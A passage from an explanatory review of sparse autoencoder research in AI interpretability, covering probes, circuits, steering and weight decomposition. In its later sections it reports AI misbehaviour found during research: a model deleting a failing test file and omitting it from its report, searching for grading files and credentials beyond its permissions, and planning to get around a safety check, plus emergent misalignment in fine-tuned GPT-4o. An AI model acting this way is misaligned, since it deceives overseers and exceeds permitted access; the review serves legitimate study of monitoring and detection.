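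In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team addressed the apparent contradiction by explaining that it still gave basic research on SAEs a low priority but hoped the tools would be useful to others. In the technical report, *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) present the release as a response to a "surge of recent work using SAEs". They were also encouraged by the research people had done with DeepMind's first collection.

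Releasing SAEs can make sense even for a team that no longer wants to study them. Most of the work comes before anyone can use an SAE, so one laboratory can do it once for everybody. A method can also count as simple once the trained models are available. In its December strategy, the team advised researchers who already have trained transcoders to treat them as a standard tool. But free tools make SAE research easier to join, as they did in 2024, so the release may have helped sustain the level of investment that the team had questioned.

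Basic research and supplying tools also overlapped. Gemma Scope 2 uses Matryoshka training to reduce absorption, and it penalises latents that are active too often. Smith and colleagues had tried a related penalty in their March post. The usual sparsity penalty in their SAEs depends only on the average number of active latents, so one latent active on every token adds as much to the penalty as a hundred latents each active on one token in a hundred.

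A small share of latents that are almost always active can make an SAE look more interpretable than it is. Suppose an SAE has 100,000 latents, and 99,000 of them each respond to one pair of words and are active on about one token in 10,000. The other 1,000 are active on every token, do nearly all the reconstruction and are not interpretable. If researchers sample latents at random, they will find 99 per cent of them interpretable. But on a typical token, only about 10 of the 1,010 active latents are interpretable, or 1 per cent. Smith and colleagues recommended weighting interpretability scores by how often each latent is active.

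One of the researchers had said in March that they would have checked the new penalty more thoroughly if they had been continuing with SAEs. The penalty was later used, so some of this research did continue, at least as part of building tools. McDougall and colleagues also invented a way to combine single-layer SAEs into ones that span several layers, without filling them with duplicate latents.

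People outside Google DeepMind trained SAEs for Gemma 4, the next generation of Gemma models. Neuronpedia (2026) lists a set from May 2026 and credits it to Decode Research. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's product page for *Gemma Scope* still presented the tools for Gemma 3. Google DeepMind may have left this work to others, though it may also be preparing something it hasn't announced.

### Anthropic's move to circuits

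Anthropic kept the idea of a sparse dictionary but used it for a more ambitious purpose. While researchers were still discussing DeepMind's March post, Anthropic published work on circuits, which are groups of features that together carry out a step of the model's computation. The main tool in this work was the cross-layer transcoder.

SAEs are badly suited to tracing such steps. A latent in one layer affects a latent in the next partly through a block of neurons, and these apply a non-linear function. The effect therefore depends on everything else that is active. A transcoder replaces the block with sparse latents that predict its output from its input. If researchers hold the model's attention patterns fixed, latent i in an earlier layer then directly adds

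zᵢ(dᵢ · eⱼ)

to the input of latent j in a later layer. Here zᵢ is the activation of latent i, dᵢ is the direction it writes, and eⱼ is the direction that latent j reads. If a "Dallas" latent has an activation of 4 and the two directions have a dot product of 0.5, it adds 2 to the input of a "Texas" latent. Researchers can add up such contributions to see which latents led to an answer.

A single concept may be spread over latents in several layers, so each latent in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. With ten layers, the transcoder needs 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 sets of output directions instead of 10, which takes more compute and memory. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only on the two smallest models.

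The method inherits some of the weaknesses of SAEs, because its latents are also approximations trained to be sparse. Conmy called Anthropic's new work exciting but saw "a lot of ifs" before it would make a real difference to safety. Another participant, apparently also from DeepMind's team, liked that the circuit papers allowed manual corrections, and took this as a sign that researchers were giving up the idea that SAEs and transcoders reveal a model's true features.

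Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was much more optimistic. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, he wrote that Anthropic was "doubling down" on interpretability, with the goal that it would reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years it would work like an MRI scan for AI, even for very advanced systems. He urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into the field.

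In Amodei's account, as in the superposition story, superposition blocked progress until Anthropic and others found that SAEs could separate the mixed concepts. His account is useful evidence of how Anthropic's leadership understood the work, though he warned that his own experience coloured it. He also acknowledged that the results were incomplete. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, so 30 million would be about 3 per cent at most.

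DeepMind's team thought the field was putting too much into one method, while Amodei's essay argued that the world was putting too little into interpretability as a whole. They could both be right, but they differed about the prospects of methods based on sparse dictionaries. Amodei was optimistic mainly because of the new circuits and an exercise in which teams looked for a deliberately planted flaw in a model, some of them using interpretability tools. He didn't compare these tools with simpler methods. He also had a commercial interest, since Anthropic hoped that explaining its models' decisions would give it an advantage over competitors.

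At Anthropic, Lindsey's team of five combined SAE latents, probes and steering, and pursued whatever looked interesting. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Lindsey considered objective tasks a useful final check but was wary of focusing on them during the research. His team and Nanda's differed more over when to test an idea than over which tools to use.

OpenAI's researchers also kept using SAEs after DeepMind's announcement, as in Tillman and Mossing's monitoring study. That study doesn't show how much of OpenAI's interpretability work depended on SAEs.

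### How independent were these judgements?

DeepMind's team presented its decision as a response to its own results and to parallel work by others. But the same people had taken part in some of that work:

| Study cited in the March post | Subject | Authors shared with the March post |
|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Probing | Rajamanoharan, Nanda |
| Farrell and colleagues | Unlearning | Conmy |
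| Wu and colleagues | Steering | None |
| Apollo Research | Detecting deception | None |

Because of this overlap, the four studies are not fully independent tests of SAEs. People who work together tend to choose similar tasks and baselines, and they hear about each other's disappointing results early. Wu and colleagues shared no authors with DeepMind's team, but they tested SAEs that DeepMind had trained, so a flaw peculiar to those SAEs could have affected both studies. Apollo's study is the most independent of the four because it used a Llama model, and its results were also less one-sided.

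The shared authors had little reason to want SAEs to fail, however. DeepMind's team had invested heavily in the method, and Kantamneni and Engels had hoped it would win. A group that reports bad news about its own work is more believable than a rival, but its members can still share mistakes about what to test.

DeepMind and Anthropic also influenced each other. Nanda's team thanked Lindsey, Marks and other Anthropic researchers for comments on its December strategy, and credited Marks, Stephen Casper and several others with making many of the same points earlier. *SAEBench* lists both Nanda and Marks as authors. When people from the two companies agree that SAEs are better for discovery than for finding a model's true features, it is partly because they have long discussed these ideas with each other.

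Casper's judgement is more independent, because he published his doubts ten months before DeepMind's announcement and hadn't built his research on SAEs. He had set SAEs much the same practical test that DeepMind's team later applied to its own work.

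## What do defenders say sparse autoencoders are still good for?

Casper and Google DeepMind's team judged sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by whether they beat other methods on tasks chosen in advance. Few defenders dispute the results. They argue instead that researchers can use SAEs to find things nobody thought to look for, and to help remove an unwanted mechanism from a model when no labelled data single it out. Some also point to laboratories that already use SAEs on commercial models, and some ask for more time.

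### Finding unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs have done well at finding unknown concepts, but badly on tasks that start with a known one. They separate these tasks by whether the concept is an input or an output. The concept is an input when researchers probe for harmful requests, steer a model towards dinosaurs or remove its knowledge of biology, because they name it at the start. It is an output when they ask which concepts make people click on a headline.

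A concept is "unknown" here if the researcher can't say beforehand that it is the one that answers the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, we all know what surprise is, but we may not know whether surprising headlines get more clicks.

The reason for the distinction is that researchers must name a concept before they can train a probe or write a prompt for it, whereas an SAE gives them thousands of candidate concepts to search through.

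Their main example is a method that Rajiv Movva and colleagues published in 2025 for generating hypotheses about collections of texts. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes its three steps. An SAE first turns each document's embedding, a single vector for the whole text, into a sparse list of latents. A statistical method then selects the latents that best predict an outcome, such as the number of clicks. Finally, a language model compares documents that strongly activate a selected latent with documents that don't activate it, and describes how they differ. The resulting hypothesis might be that headlines about protests get more clicks.

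According to Peng and colleagues, this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using topic models, which group words that tend to occur together. It also did better than the same procedure without the SAE, the most informative comparison because it isolates what the SAE adds. People rated the hypotheses as more helpful too. However, the same five researchers developed the method and wrote the defence, so this isn't independent support.

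If a researcher tests 10,000 latents at the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 500 will seem to predict clicks by chance, so the surviving hypotheses have to be tested again on new headlines. Peng and colleagues see this second test as one reason SAEs suit discovery. Every miss would be a failure in a monitoring system, but a latent that misses half of the headlines about protests can still suggest the right hypothesis, which the researcher can then check without the latent.

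This answer covers unreliable latents but not concepts that have no latent, because researchers can't get hypotheses about those concepts from the SAE to test.

The other main example comes from Anthropic's circuit tracing. A language model was writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it started the second line, latents were active for words that rhyme with "it" and for "rabbit", which it later used to end the line. Further experiments confirmed that the model had planned the rhyme. When the model was given 36 + 59, one latent represented sums ending in 5 and another represented sums of about 40 plus about 50, and together they led to 95. Few people would have guessed these mechanisms in advance. But the study used transcoders, which Peng and colleagues count as SAEs for convenience, so it is better evidence for sparse dictionaries in general than for SAEs.

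They also cite a 2025 study by Tjuatja and Neubig, who used an SAE-based method to compare two sizes of an open model called OLMo 2. The larger model gave a higher probability to archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would". Probably no one would think to test for that without a hint.

The distinction fits most of the evidence, with exceptions on both sides. *SAeUron* did well at removing named styles and objects from images, and Peng and colleagues accept that such positive results with known concepts are increasing. In the other direction, Smith and colleagues had used SAEs to find spurious patterns in their data, but noted that Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results by reading the texts that most strongly activated a linear probe. Kantamneni and Engels still found the SAE considerably easier to use, and expected the probe to miss a pattern that was only the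 second or third most relevant in a dataset.

Peng and colleagues proposed the distinction to reconcile existing results. Before the tests, DeepMind's team had expected SAEs to help detect a known concept in unfamiliar data, and nobody seems to have predicted that they would fail at this and succeed at discovery. The hope that SAEs would reveal the unexpected is older, since Elhage and colleagues wanted a list of features partly to catch dangers that no one had thought of. But they wanted a complete list, while defenders now claim only that SAEs can provide a useful one. One of DeepMind's researchers made the same point in the exchange with Marks, writing that finding "unknown unknowns" remained promising but was a weaker claim on its own.

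An explanation devised after the results are known can still be correct, but it needs new tests. A good test would choose the discovery tasks in advance and give people using SAEs the same amount of time as people using the best alternatives.

Other researchers have since taken up the method. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) uses an SAE trained on one body of text to generate concepts and then tests them formally on another. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation* controls for other variables when selecting latents, so a researcher could look for concepts that predict clicks after accounting for which newspaper ran the headline.

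These studies use SAEs to learn about texts and the people who write or read them. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether the latents match the features a language model uses, or whether the superposition story is true. The discovery defence is therefore more convincing for social science than for the original aim of AI safety, which requires discoveries about the model itself.

### Oversight without labels

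Marks attributes only about 35 per cent of interpretability's expected value to finding problems nobody anticipated. He expects most of the value to come from cases where people know which mechanism they want to remove but have no data that separate it from the one they want to keep.

One of his examples is a model that answers people's questions. It may have learned to give the answer that it considers correct, or the answer that the person considers correct. Suppose it scores each possible answer as

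w·b + (1 − w)·p

where b is 1 if the model considers the answer correct and 0 otherwise, and p is the same for the person. If the model and the person agree on every training question, all values of w give the same scores, and training can't distinguish between them. The difference shows only when the person is wrong. With w = 1 the model then gives the answer it considers correct, and with w = 0 it repeats the person's mistake.

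If researchers can't collect questions on which two mechanisms give different answers, they have no labels to train a probe to tell them apart. An SAE might still have separate latents for the two mechanisms, and a person could read their descriptions and delete one. SHIFT did this for gender in biographies of professors and nurses. Marks wasn't sure that SAEs are useful for discovering such a bias, but he was impressed that once people knew about it, they could remove it without any biographies of female professors or male nurses.

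He knew of only one other technique that works under these conditions, the concept bottleneck network, which developers build around concepts they choose before training. Deleting gendered words worked nearly as well, which made him less confident that SHIFT would succeed on harder problems. He didn't think this affected the argument that interpretability could solve a problem that almost no other technique can.

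A commenter doubted that the problem would arise in practice if people put as much effort into creating the data as they would otherwise put into interpretability. In Marks's example, they could take exam questions with known answers and find people who get them wrong. This would separate the two mechanisms on questions that somebody can check, but not on questions that no human can answer, where the worry is greatest. A probe trained on the exam questions might not work on those. But people also rely on texts they can understand when they describe an SAE's latents, so those descriptions might not hold there either.

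Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from 2026, give each side some support. In the system card, its report on those tests, Anthropic describes how it measured whether the model recognised that it was being tested. Creating the data was evidently not difficult, since an automated pipeline wrote pairs of prompts that described the same situation with and without a statement that it was a test. The researchers then calculated the difference-in-means direction from these pairs.

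But the resulting probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with another method, possibly because the prompts announced the test, while the researchers wanted to detect when the model recognises an unannounced one. The commenter may therefore be right that people can usually create data, and Marks may be right that the data won't always isolate what they care about.

Anthropic also used contrasting pairs to choose which SAE latents to monitor during training. The SAE's ability to work without labels was no advantage in that case, because the researchers made labelled examples anyway.

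Researchers could test Marks's argument directly by hiding the data that separate two mechanisms and using them only for the final score. One group would try to remove the unwanted mechanism with an SAE, while another would spend the same number of hours creating its own data. The result would depend on how hard the mechanism is to isolate, so a conclusive test would need several tasks of varying difficulty.

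### Auditing and emergent misalignment

Amodei had been encouraged by an auditing game that Anthropic researchers ran in 2025, a search for a planted flaw. Marks, who worked on the game, later reported that semantic search was a good baseline. Semantic search finds texts by their meaning and doesn't require looking inside the model.

Marks concluded that training data are easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised, and that interpretability has an advantage on fewer tasks than he had thought. A developer could therefore have used another method. An outside auditor who has the model but not its training data can't search the data, so an SAE might still be useful to them.

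In a more detailed example from OpenAI, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) examined why models that learn one narrow kind of bad behaviour often start to behave badly in general. Each of the main training sets contained 6,000 examples. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

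The OpenAI researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million latents to compare the model before and after this training. They measured each latent's average activation on 44 test prompts and kept 1,000 latents that had become more active. They then added each of these latents' directions to the original model and selected the ten that caused the most misbehaviour without making the answers incoherent. Subtracting the same directions from the misaligned models reduced their misbehaviour. Finally, the researchers read the texts that most strongly activated the ten latents.

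The most effective latent responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it "toxic persona". Several others responded to sarcasm. The researchers propose that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, and that training on bad advice makes it more likely to imitate some of these characters, including the rest of their behaviour.

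Another method could have found a direction that controls the misbehaviour. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) uses difference-in-means to derive one from 50 pairs of harmless and misaligned responses. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites 2025 work by Soligo and others, who found that separately trained misaligned models share nearly the same direction.

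A direction taken from a single average difference doesn't come with an explanation, and it may partly reflect the content or style of the responses. With the SAE, the OpenAI researchers found several readable candidates with different effects. Adding the "toxic persona" direction made the model recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it less accurate, while a latent for sarcasm and satire could also make its answers factually wrong. A single average difference would have made this distinction harder to see.

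The researchers could also have got the idea of a persona without an SAE. They had rewarded another model, o3-mini, for bad answers, and in its written reasoning it sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona or one called "AntiGPT". Someone who read this could have suspected that personas were involved, written prompts to bring them out and tested the resulting direction. Wang and colleagues say that SAEs helped them progress faster than simpler methods did. This is their impression, and they give no timings, but it is plausible that the SAE saved them time on a result they could probably have reached another way.

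The "toxic persona" latent might also give early warning. It became substantially more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, even though the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. The model began to misbehave on that test when 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad. A developer who investigated every rise in the latent would catch problems early, but would also investigate models that show no general misbehaviour.

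A second case, a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems, is more convincing. This model also scored zero on the main test, but other tests showed it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The latent was more active in this model too, so it revealed a real problem the main test had missed. A direction built from average differences might have revealed it too.

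The OpenAI researchers acknowledge that this was a relatively easy case, because they already knew about the misbehaviour, a language model could easily detect it, and the extra training was brief. They also ranked the latents on the training examples alone, without the test prompts known to elicit misbehaviour. The "toxic persona" latent and three sarcasm latents still came in the top 100 of 2.1 million, few enough for a person to read. But to find out which of the 100 caused the problem, they would have needed to know what behaviour to test for.

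To repair a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, they trained it on 120 examples of secure code, without using an SAE. The model then gave misaligned answers only 0.1 per cent of the time.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used SAEs to monitor a commercial model, Claude Mythos Preview, during training. It tracked latents for a prepared list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. It regularly sampled transcripts and flagged those in which a latent's highest activation exceeded the 99th percentile of a reference set. If the transcripts resembled the reference set, about 1,000 of every 100,000 would be flagged for each latent. Claude therefore grouped the flagged transcripts and removed uninteresting groups, such as fiction about the concept, before people reviewed the most worrying ones.

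In one flagged transcript, the model searched the file system for information about how its task would be graded. In another, the model couldn't delete some files because the training environment had no tool for it, so it emptied them instead. A latent for guilt and shame was active while it planned this. Anthropic worried that rewarding such workarounds could teach the model to ignore restrictions more generally. Anthropic fixed some of the training problems that the monitoring revealed, but never used the latents' activations directly as a training signal.

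The monitoring led Anthropic to change how it trained a real model, which is good evidence that SAEs are useful in practice but weaker evidence that they were necessary. The concepts were known in advance, and SAEs have usually done worse than probes in that situation. Anthropic could have trained linear probes on the same contrasting pairs it used to choose the latents, but its account of the monitoring doesn't include a comparison. A language model that read the transcripts could also have noticed the search for grading files. SAEs were more useful when the text gave no sign of a problem. In one case, latents for secrecy and evasion were active while the model wrote a harmless-looking comment that was part of a plan to get around a safety check.

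The effects of changing these latents were harder to predict. The blog Astral Codex Ten reported that the model became even more aggressive when Anthropic blocked latents for security risks and unsafe code, because it had used them for thoughts such as "This is a security risk, so I shouldn't do it". The part of the system card that the blog discusses doesn't support this.

The experiment examined an episode in which an earlier version of the model had to submit a signed code change but lacked the credentials. When the user insisted that it had done this before, the model searched files and another program's memory for credentials. Suppressing the latent for "unsafe and risky code" made the model search less often, because it did the task by ordinary means instead. Amplifying the latent also reduced the searching, but by making the model refuse the task. In some other settings, moderate amplification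 increased misbehaviour, while stronger amplification reduced it.

Anthropic suggests that the latent represents both the risky action and the idea that it is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that amplifying the latent by s makes the action more likely by s points but, when s is above 2, also strengthens the tendency to refuse by 3(s − 2) points. The net push towards the action is then 2 points at s = 2, zero at s = 3 and −2 at s = 4. Someone who knew only the latent's description couldn't have predicted this reversal, so an accurate label isn't enough to control a model.

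Suppressing directions associated with being tested or observed did increase misaligned behaviour. Anthropic had built these directions from pairs of prompts, without an SAE. The increase was moderate and came mostly from the model cooperating more with people who wanted to misuse it.

Anthropic used several other methods in the same investigation:

| Method | Use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | Examining transcripts of aggressive actions | Latents for security risks and rule violations were often active |
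| Directions for emotions and character traits | Steering the model just before a destructive action | Frustration or caution made such actions rarer; calm made them more common |
| Text search | Looking for the origin of misbehaviour in the training data | Found closely related examples for some behaviours |
| Activation verbalisers | Describing activation vectors in words | Indicated that the model was thinking about how a grader would judge it |

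An activation verbaliser is a language model that receives another model's activation vectors and describes them in ordinary language. In one episode, the model being studied had to fix five failing tests without modifying any test files. Its changes broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and didn't mention this in its report. The verbaliser's descriptions referred to a grader on about 10 per cent of the tokens. The SAEs had an active latent for knowingly breaking rules, but none that indicated awareness of a grader. Anthropic suspected that the SAEs were too small to have learned one.

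This matters for the discovery defence because awareness of a grader is the kind of hidden reasoning an SAE should help uncover. A verbaliser can invent things, and Anthropic didn't test whether the awareness affected the model's actions. But a researcher with only the SAEs would have had no reason to suspect that the model was aware of a grader.

In the system card for two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic again cites interpretability findings as evidence that Mythos 5 is aware when it does something it shouldn't. By then, SAEs were one of several ways to reach such a conclusion.

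### The case for patience

Garriga-Alonso thinks SAEs "kind of work now" and could work quite well in future. He admits they didn't help his own research, which used networks small enough to analyse by hand. He mainly argues that nobody can fully understand how language models think without finding their concepts, and that SAEs are the best attempt so far at finding them.

He also answers the complaint that SAEs reconstruct activation vectors badly. When researchers trace how a model reaches an answer, they can treat whatever the SAE misses as an additional component, called an error node. If the error node hardly affects the answer, the latents account for that answer well. If its effect is large, the researchers at least know that something is missing.

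Garriga-Alonso suggests that designers could improve SAEs by using earlier tokens to help decide which latents should be active, using reinforcement learning to choose latents, or continually adding latents and discarding those that don't help. He also considers the possibility that features are points between typical examples, or archetypes, rather than directions. If that is true, researchers would need a method built on a different assumption, and its success would be little evidence in favour of today's SAEs.

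Kantamneni and Engels are more cautious. They accept that many scientific advances took years to pay off and that some future kind of SAE may prove useful. They think it is reasonable for anyone with a promising idea to keep working on SAEs, but they distinguish this from believing that current SAEs are already good tools.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, makes a broader argument for patience. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which he presents as his personal opinion, he defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks. He compares simpler methods to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which shows what is happening and often reveals several false assumptions at once. Gao also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones, and argues that if researchers know why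 a safety method works, they are more likely to know whether it will keep working.

Gao is most hopeful about a different technique, which trains new models with few connections so that their circuits are easier to understand. A well-known 2022 study explained one simple behaviour with more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. At 64 channels per head, that is over 1,500 channels. Gao reports that his team can explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because his team built models to be easier to interpret, while the earlier study explained an existing one. He mentions a variant of SAEs among other promising approaches, but he doesn't argue in his essay for more work on standard SAEs.

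One commenter argued that no human could fully understand an AI system, because it absorbs too much detail about the world for anyone to hold. Even answering a single question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model. The commenter saw little reason to call the goal ambitious if it is only to produce more reliable explanations than other methods do. The commenter still wanted this research to continue, partly because it seemed more likely to apply to very different future systems.

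Another commenter argued for continuing because developers who train or select models to look safe according to some internal signal also favour models that hide problems from that signal. A deeper understanding might help developers correct the cause. The commenter thought an approach should count as promising if it could produce useful results with ten years of effort and perhaps a great deal of work by AI systems. By that standard, hardly any result in the next few years could be evidence against an approach.

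Some of the claims can be tested sooner. Heap and colleagues found similar interpretability scores for trained and random models. Garriga-Alonso attributes this mainly to poor automatic descriptions, which he expects to improve as AI improves. Language models have since become much more capable, so researchers could repeat the experiment with better descriptions. If the trained and random models still scored about the same, his explanation would probably be wrong.

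Artificial data with known features would provide a stricter test of SAEs. If new SAE designs still failed to recover features that other methods can find in the same data, saying that SAEs need more time would be a weak argument for them, even if it remained a good argument for basic research in general.

Gao would measure progress towards full understanding much as Sharkey's critic proposed in 2024, by replacing parts of the model's computation with what the explanations predict. He says all existing techniques score exactly zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers have to use easier ones for now. His nearest concrete goal is a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018. If scores on the strict tests stayed at zero through years of well-funded work, that would count against his programme. If they rose only for models with sparse connections,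 that would justify his patience but favour moving effort away from SAEs.

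## What would count as too much investment, and what was given up?

Researchers who keep working on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) give up other work they could do in that time. The field over-invested if the last months it spent on SAEs had a lower expected value than the same months spent on the best alternative, judged by what people could have known at the time.

By this definition, a sensible bet that fails isn't over-investment. People who try a method with a one-in-ten chance of transforming a field will probably be disappointed, but they may still have been right to try it. The definition also concerns the last months of work rather than the average, so the hundredth SAE project on a language model may have been a poor idea even if the first was an excellent one.

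### An example with invented numbers

Let an ordinary interpretability project be worth 1. An SAE project is worth 20 if it leads to a breakthrough and 0.5 if it doesn't. If its probability of success is p, it beats an ordinary project when

20p + 0.5(1 − p) > 1

This is true when p is above about 2.6 per cent, so a researcher in early 2023 didn't need to be very optimistic to start one.

Making the same discovery twice is worth little, so a later project is worthwhile only if it raises the chance that somebody achieves the breakthrough by at least about 2.6 percentage points, with these values. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that SAEs can work at all, and that if they can, each project has a 50 per cent chance of showing it. The first project then has a 5 per cent chance of success. The second matters only if SAEs can work and the first project failed to show it, so it adds 2.5 points,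 just short of the threshold, and the tenth adds about 0.01 points.

If every project were instead a separate gamble with its own 5 per cent chance, the first 14 would be worth doing. So the reasonable number of SAE projects depends heavily on how much they had in common. In 2024, researchers announced six new SAE designs on LessWrong within nine months, and the field judged such designs mostly by proxies like reconstruction error. That looks more like repeated attempts at one question than separate gambles.

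Someone who thought a full list of features might prevent an AI catastrophe would value a breakthrough at far more than 20. But if the projects all depend on the same question, a more valuable breakthrough justifies surprisingly few extra projects. If a breakthrough were worth 1,000, the first seven projects would be worth doing, but the eighth wouldn't.

In this example, comparing SAEs with simpler methods seems more useful than designing new SAEs. Once the chance of a breakthrough is close to zero, each further SAE project loses half the value of an ordinary project. If a comparison leads researchers to drop 20 SAE projects, it saves the value of ten ordinary projects, even if they learn nothing about language models from it.

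### Probes and baselines

Linear probes take so few resources that SAE work can hardly have crowded them out, but researchers were late to compare the two. Google DeepMind's team published its result on harmful requests almost 18 months after *Towards Monosemanticity*. The test used about 4,000 training examples and a much older kind of classifier. The team could have run it as soon as it had SAEs for Gemma 2, in the summer of 2024, and other groups could have run a smaller version before that.

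This is the best evidence that part of the investment was unwise even at the time. Nobody in early 2024 could have known how the comparison would turn out, but critics were already pointing out that it was missing. The field lost little probing research because of the delay, but it went without a good deal of information about where to put its effort.

SAE research also improved the probes. Kantamneni and colleagues built their attention probe to test whether an apparent success for SAEs was real, and they might not have built it without that result.

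### Representation engineering

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) argued that researchers should stop working upwards from neurons and circuits. They recommended representation engineering, a line of research Hendrycks had helped develop. In this approach, researchers start with a high-level property such as honesty, look for the pattern of activity that goes with it, and strengthen or weaken that pattern.

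Their case against mechanistic interpretability rests partly on the size of models. The weights of a modern model fill terabytes, so no paragraph could explain them, and any summary short enough for a person to grasp will leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. This is a good argument against hoping to understand a whole model at once. But it also applies to representation engineering, which must lose unusual cases too, since a single direction for honesty is an even shorter summary than an SAE's dictionary.

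They also listed past disappointments under the heading "High Investment, No Returns". DeepMind researchers spent months on one circuit in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and the components they found did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a classifier, barely changed when researchers replaced some of the classifier's layers with random numbers. Heap and colleagues later used random models to test SAEs in a similar way. SAE researchers therefore had a well-known example of an attractive explanation that failed, and a simple way to test for such failures.

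Hendrycks and Hiscott called the returns "roughly nonexistent", which is too harsh if it includes what researchers have learned about models. The newsletter version of their article also overstated DeepMind's decision, reporting that the company had given mechanistic interpretability a lower priority. The version on the website of the magazine AI Frontiers correctly says that DeepMind gave SAEs a lower priority.

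The article credits representation engineering with making models more honest, more resistant to attack and able to unlearn dangerous concepts. It gives no figures for these results and doesn't compare them with SAE results. Other evidence also favours representation engineering but is narrower. Difference-in-means, a simple method of the same general kind, steered models somewhat better than SAEs did in *AxBench*, and Anthropic used directions from contrasting prompts when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview.

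One reader of the article saw no reason both approaches couldn't be useful. Like representation engineering, an SAE finds patterns spread over many neurons, and the main difference is whether a person names the concept beforehand. Another reader still wanted research on methods that find concepts without labels, but noticed a weakness in one of Anthropic's demonstrations. To make a model represent China instead of Texas, Anthropic multiplied the "Texas" latents by −2. If those latents had captured the concept cleanly, setting them to zero should have been enough.

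Representation engineering developed over the same years as SAEs, and nothing suggests that SAE work slowed it. If SAEs had been less popular, some SAE researchers might have worked on representation engineering instead, but they might also have left interpretability.

Hendrycks and Hiscott wanted less money and talent to go to mechanistic interpretability as a whole. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* had made a similar case, though some of its doubts were, by its own account, feelings rather than arguments. Yudkowsky and Soares take the opposite view in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They guess that in early 2025 interpretability had about 0.1 per cent as many people as work on making AI more capable, and 0.01 per cent as much funding. They think the field is far from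 solving the big problems but would still spend a billion dollars on it. They could accept that SAEs got too large a share of interpretability research without wanting that research to shrink.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction tests whether a simple explanation matches what a network does. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it starts by adding the first two and storing their sum in a particular place. The researcher runs the network on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 6, then copies the contents of that place from the second run into the first. If the explanation is right, the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.

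Korznikov and colleagues followed the same logic when they swapped latent values between "Paris" and "Tokyo". So causal abstraction is only partly a rival to SAEs, because it can also be used to check them. It can show that an explanation is wrong, but a person or another method still has to propose the explanation.

SAE researchers knew about this work. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop causal abstraction, co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with Sharkey, Nanda and many others who had worked on SAEs. More tests of this kind in 2024 would probably have exposed weak latents sooner. There is no direct evidence that SAEs drew people away from developing the method.

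### Taking the weights apart

Lee Sharkey moved from SAEs to decomposing models' weights. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), one reason to study weights is that training writes a model's mechanisms into them, and another is that methods that study activations leave problems such as split features unsolved.

The most developed version comes from Sharkey's group at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and its collaborators. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces and a small remainder:

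W = Σ꜀ u꜀v꜀ᵀ + Δ

Each piece reads one direction, v꜀, from the activation vector and writes another, u꜀. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A separate network estimates which pieces the model needs for each token. Training pushes the network to select few pieces and requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when the researchers remove any combination of the unneeded ones.

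Suppose one piece adds 2 to the score of a word and another subtracts 2. A weaker test would count both as unneeded because removing them together leaves the score unchanged, but the stricter test keeps them because removing either one alone changes it. Without this requirement, the method could create a separate piece for every text in the training data. These pieces would reproduce the model's answers like a lookup table, without explaining how the model produces them.

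Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 pieces in use, with roughly 205 needed for each token. Many pieces respond to a recognisable kind of text, including in the attention layers, where a single computation is often spread over several attention heads. They also altered how the model predicts emoticons by changing one piece by hand.

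They also measured how much of the model's training compute the pieces recover, the standard Sharkey's critic proposed in 2024. With only the needed pieces left in place, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 8 to 12 per cent of its training. OpenAI had reported 10 per cent for GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million latents in a single layer. The new method scored about the same while replacing weights throughout the model, though scores from such different models are hard to compare. Both scores are far below the 75 per cent in the critic's bet.

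The comparison with transcoders is less clear. The pieces preserved the model's predictions better with the same number of active parts, but the researchers had trained them to match the model's final output, while transcoders usually learn to match each layer. When both methods had the same training goals, the pieces no longer had a clear advantage. The transcoders did badly when the test differed from their training goal, and the pieces did better.

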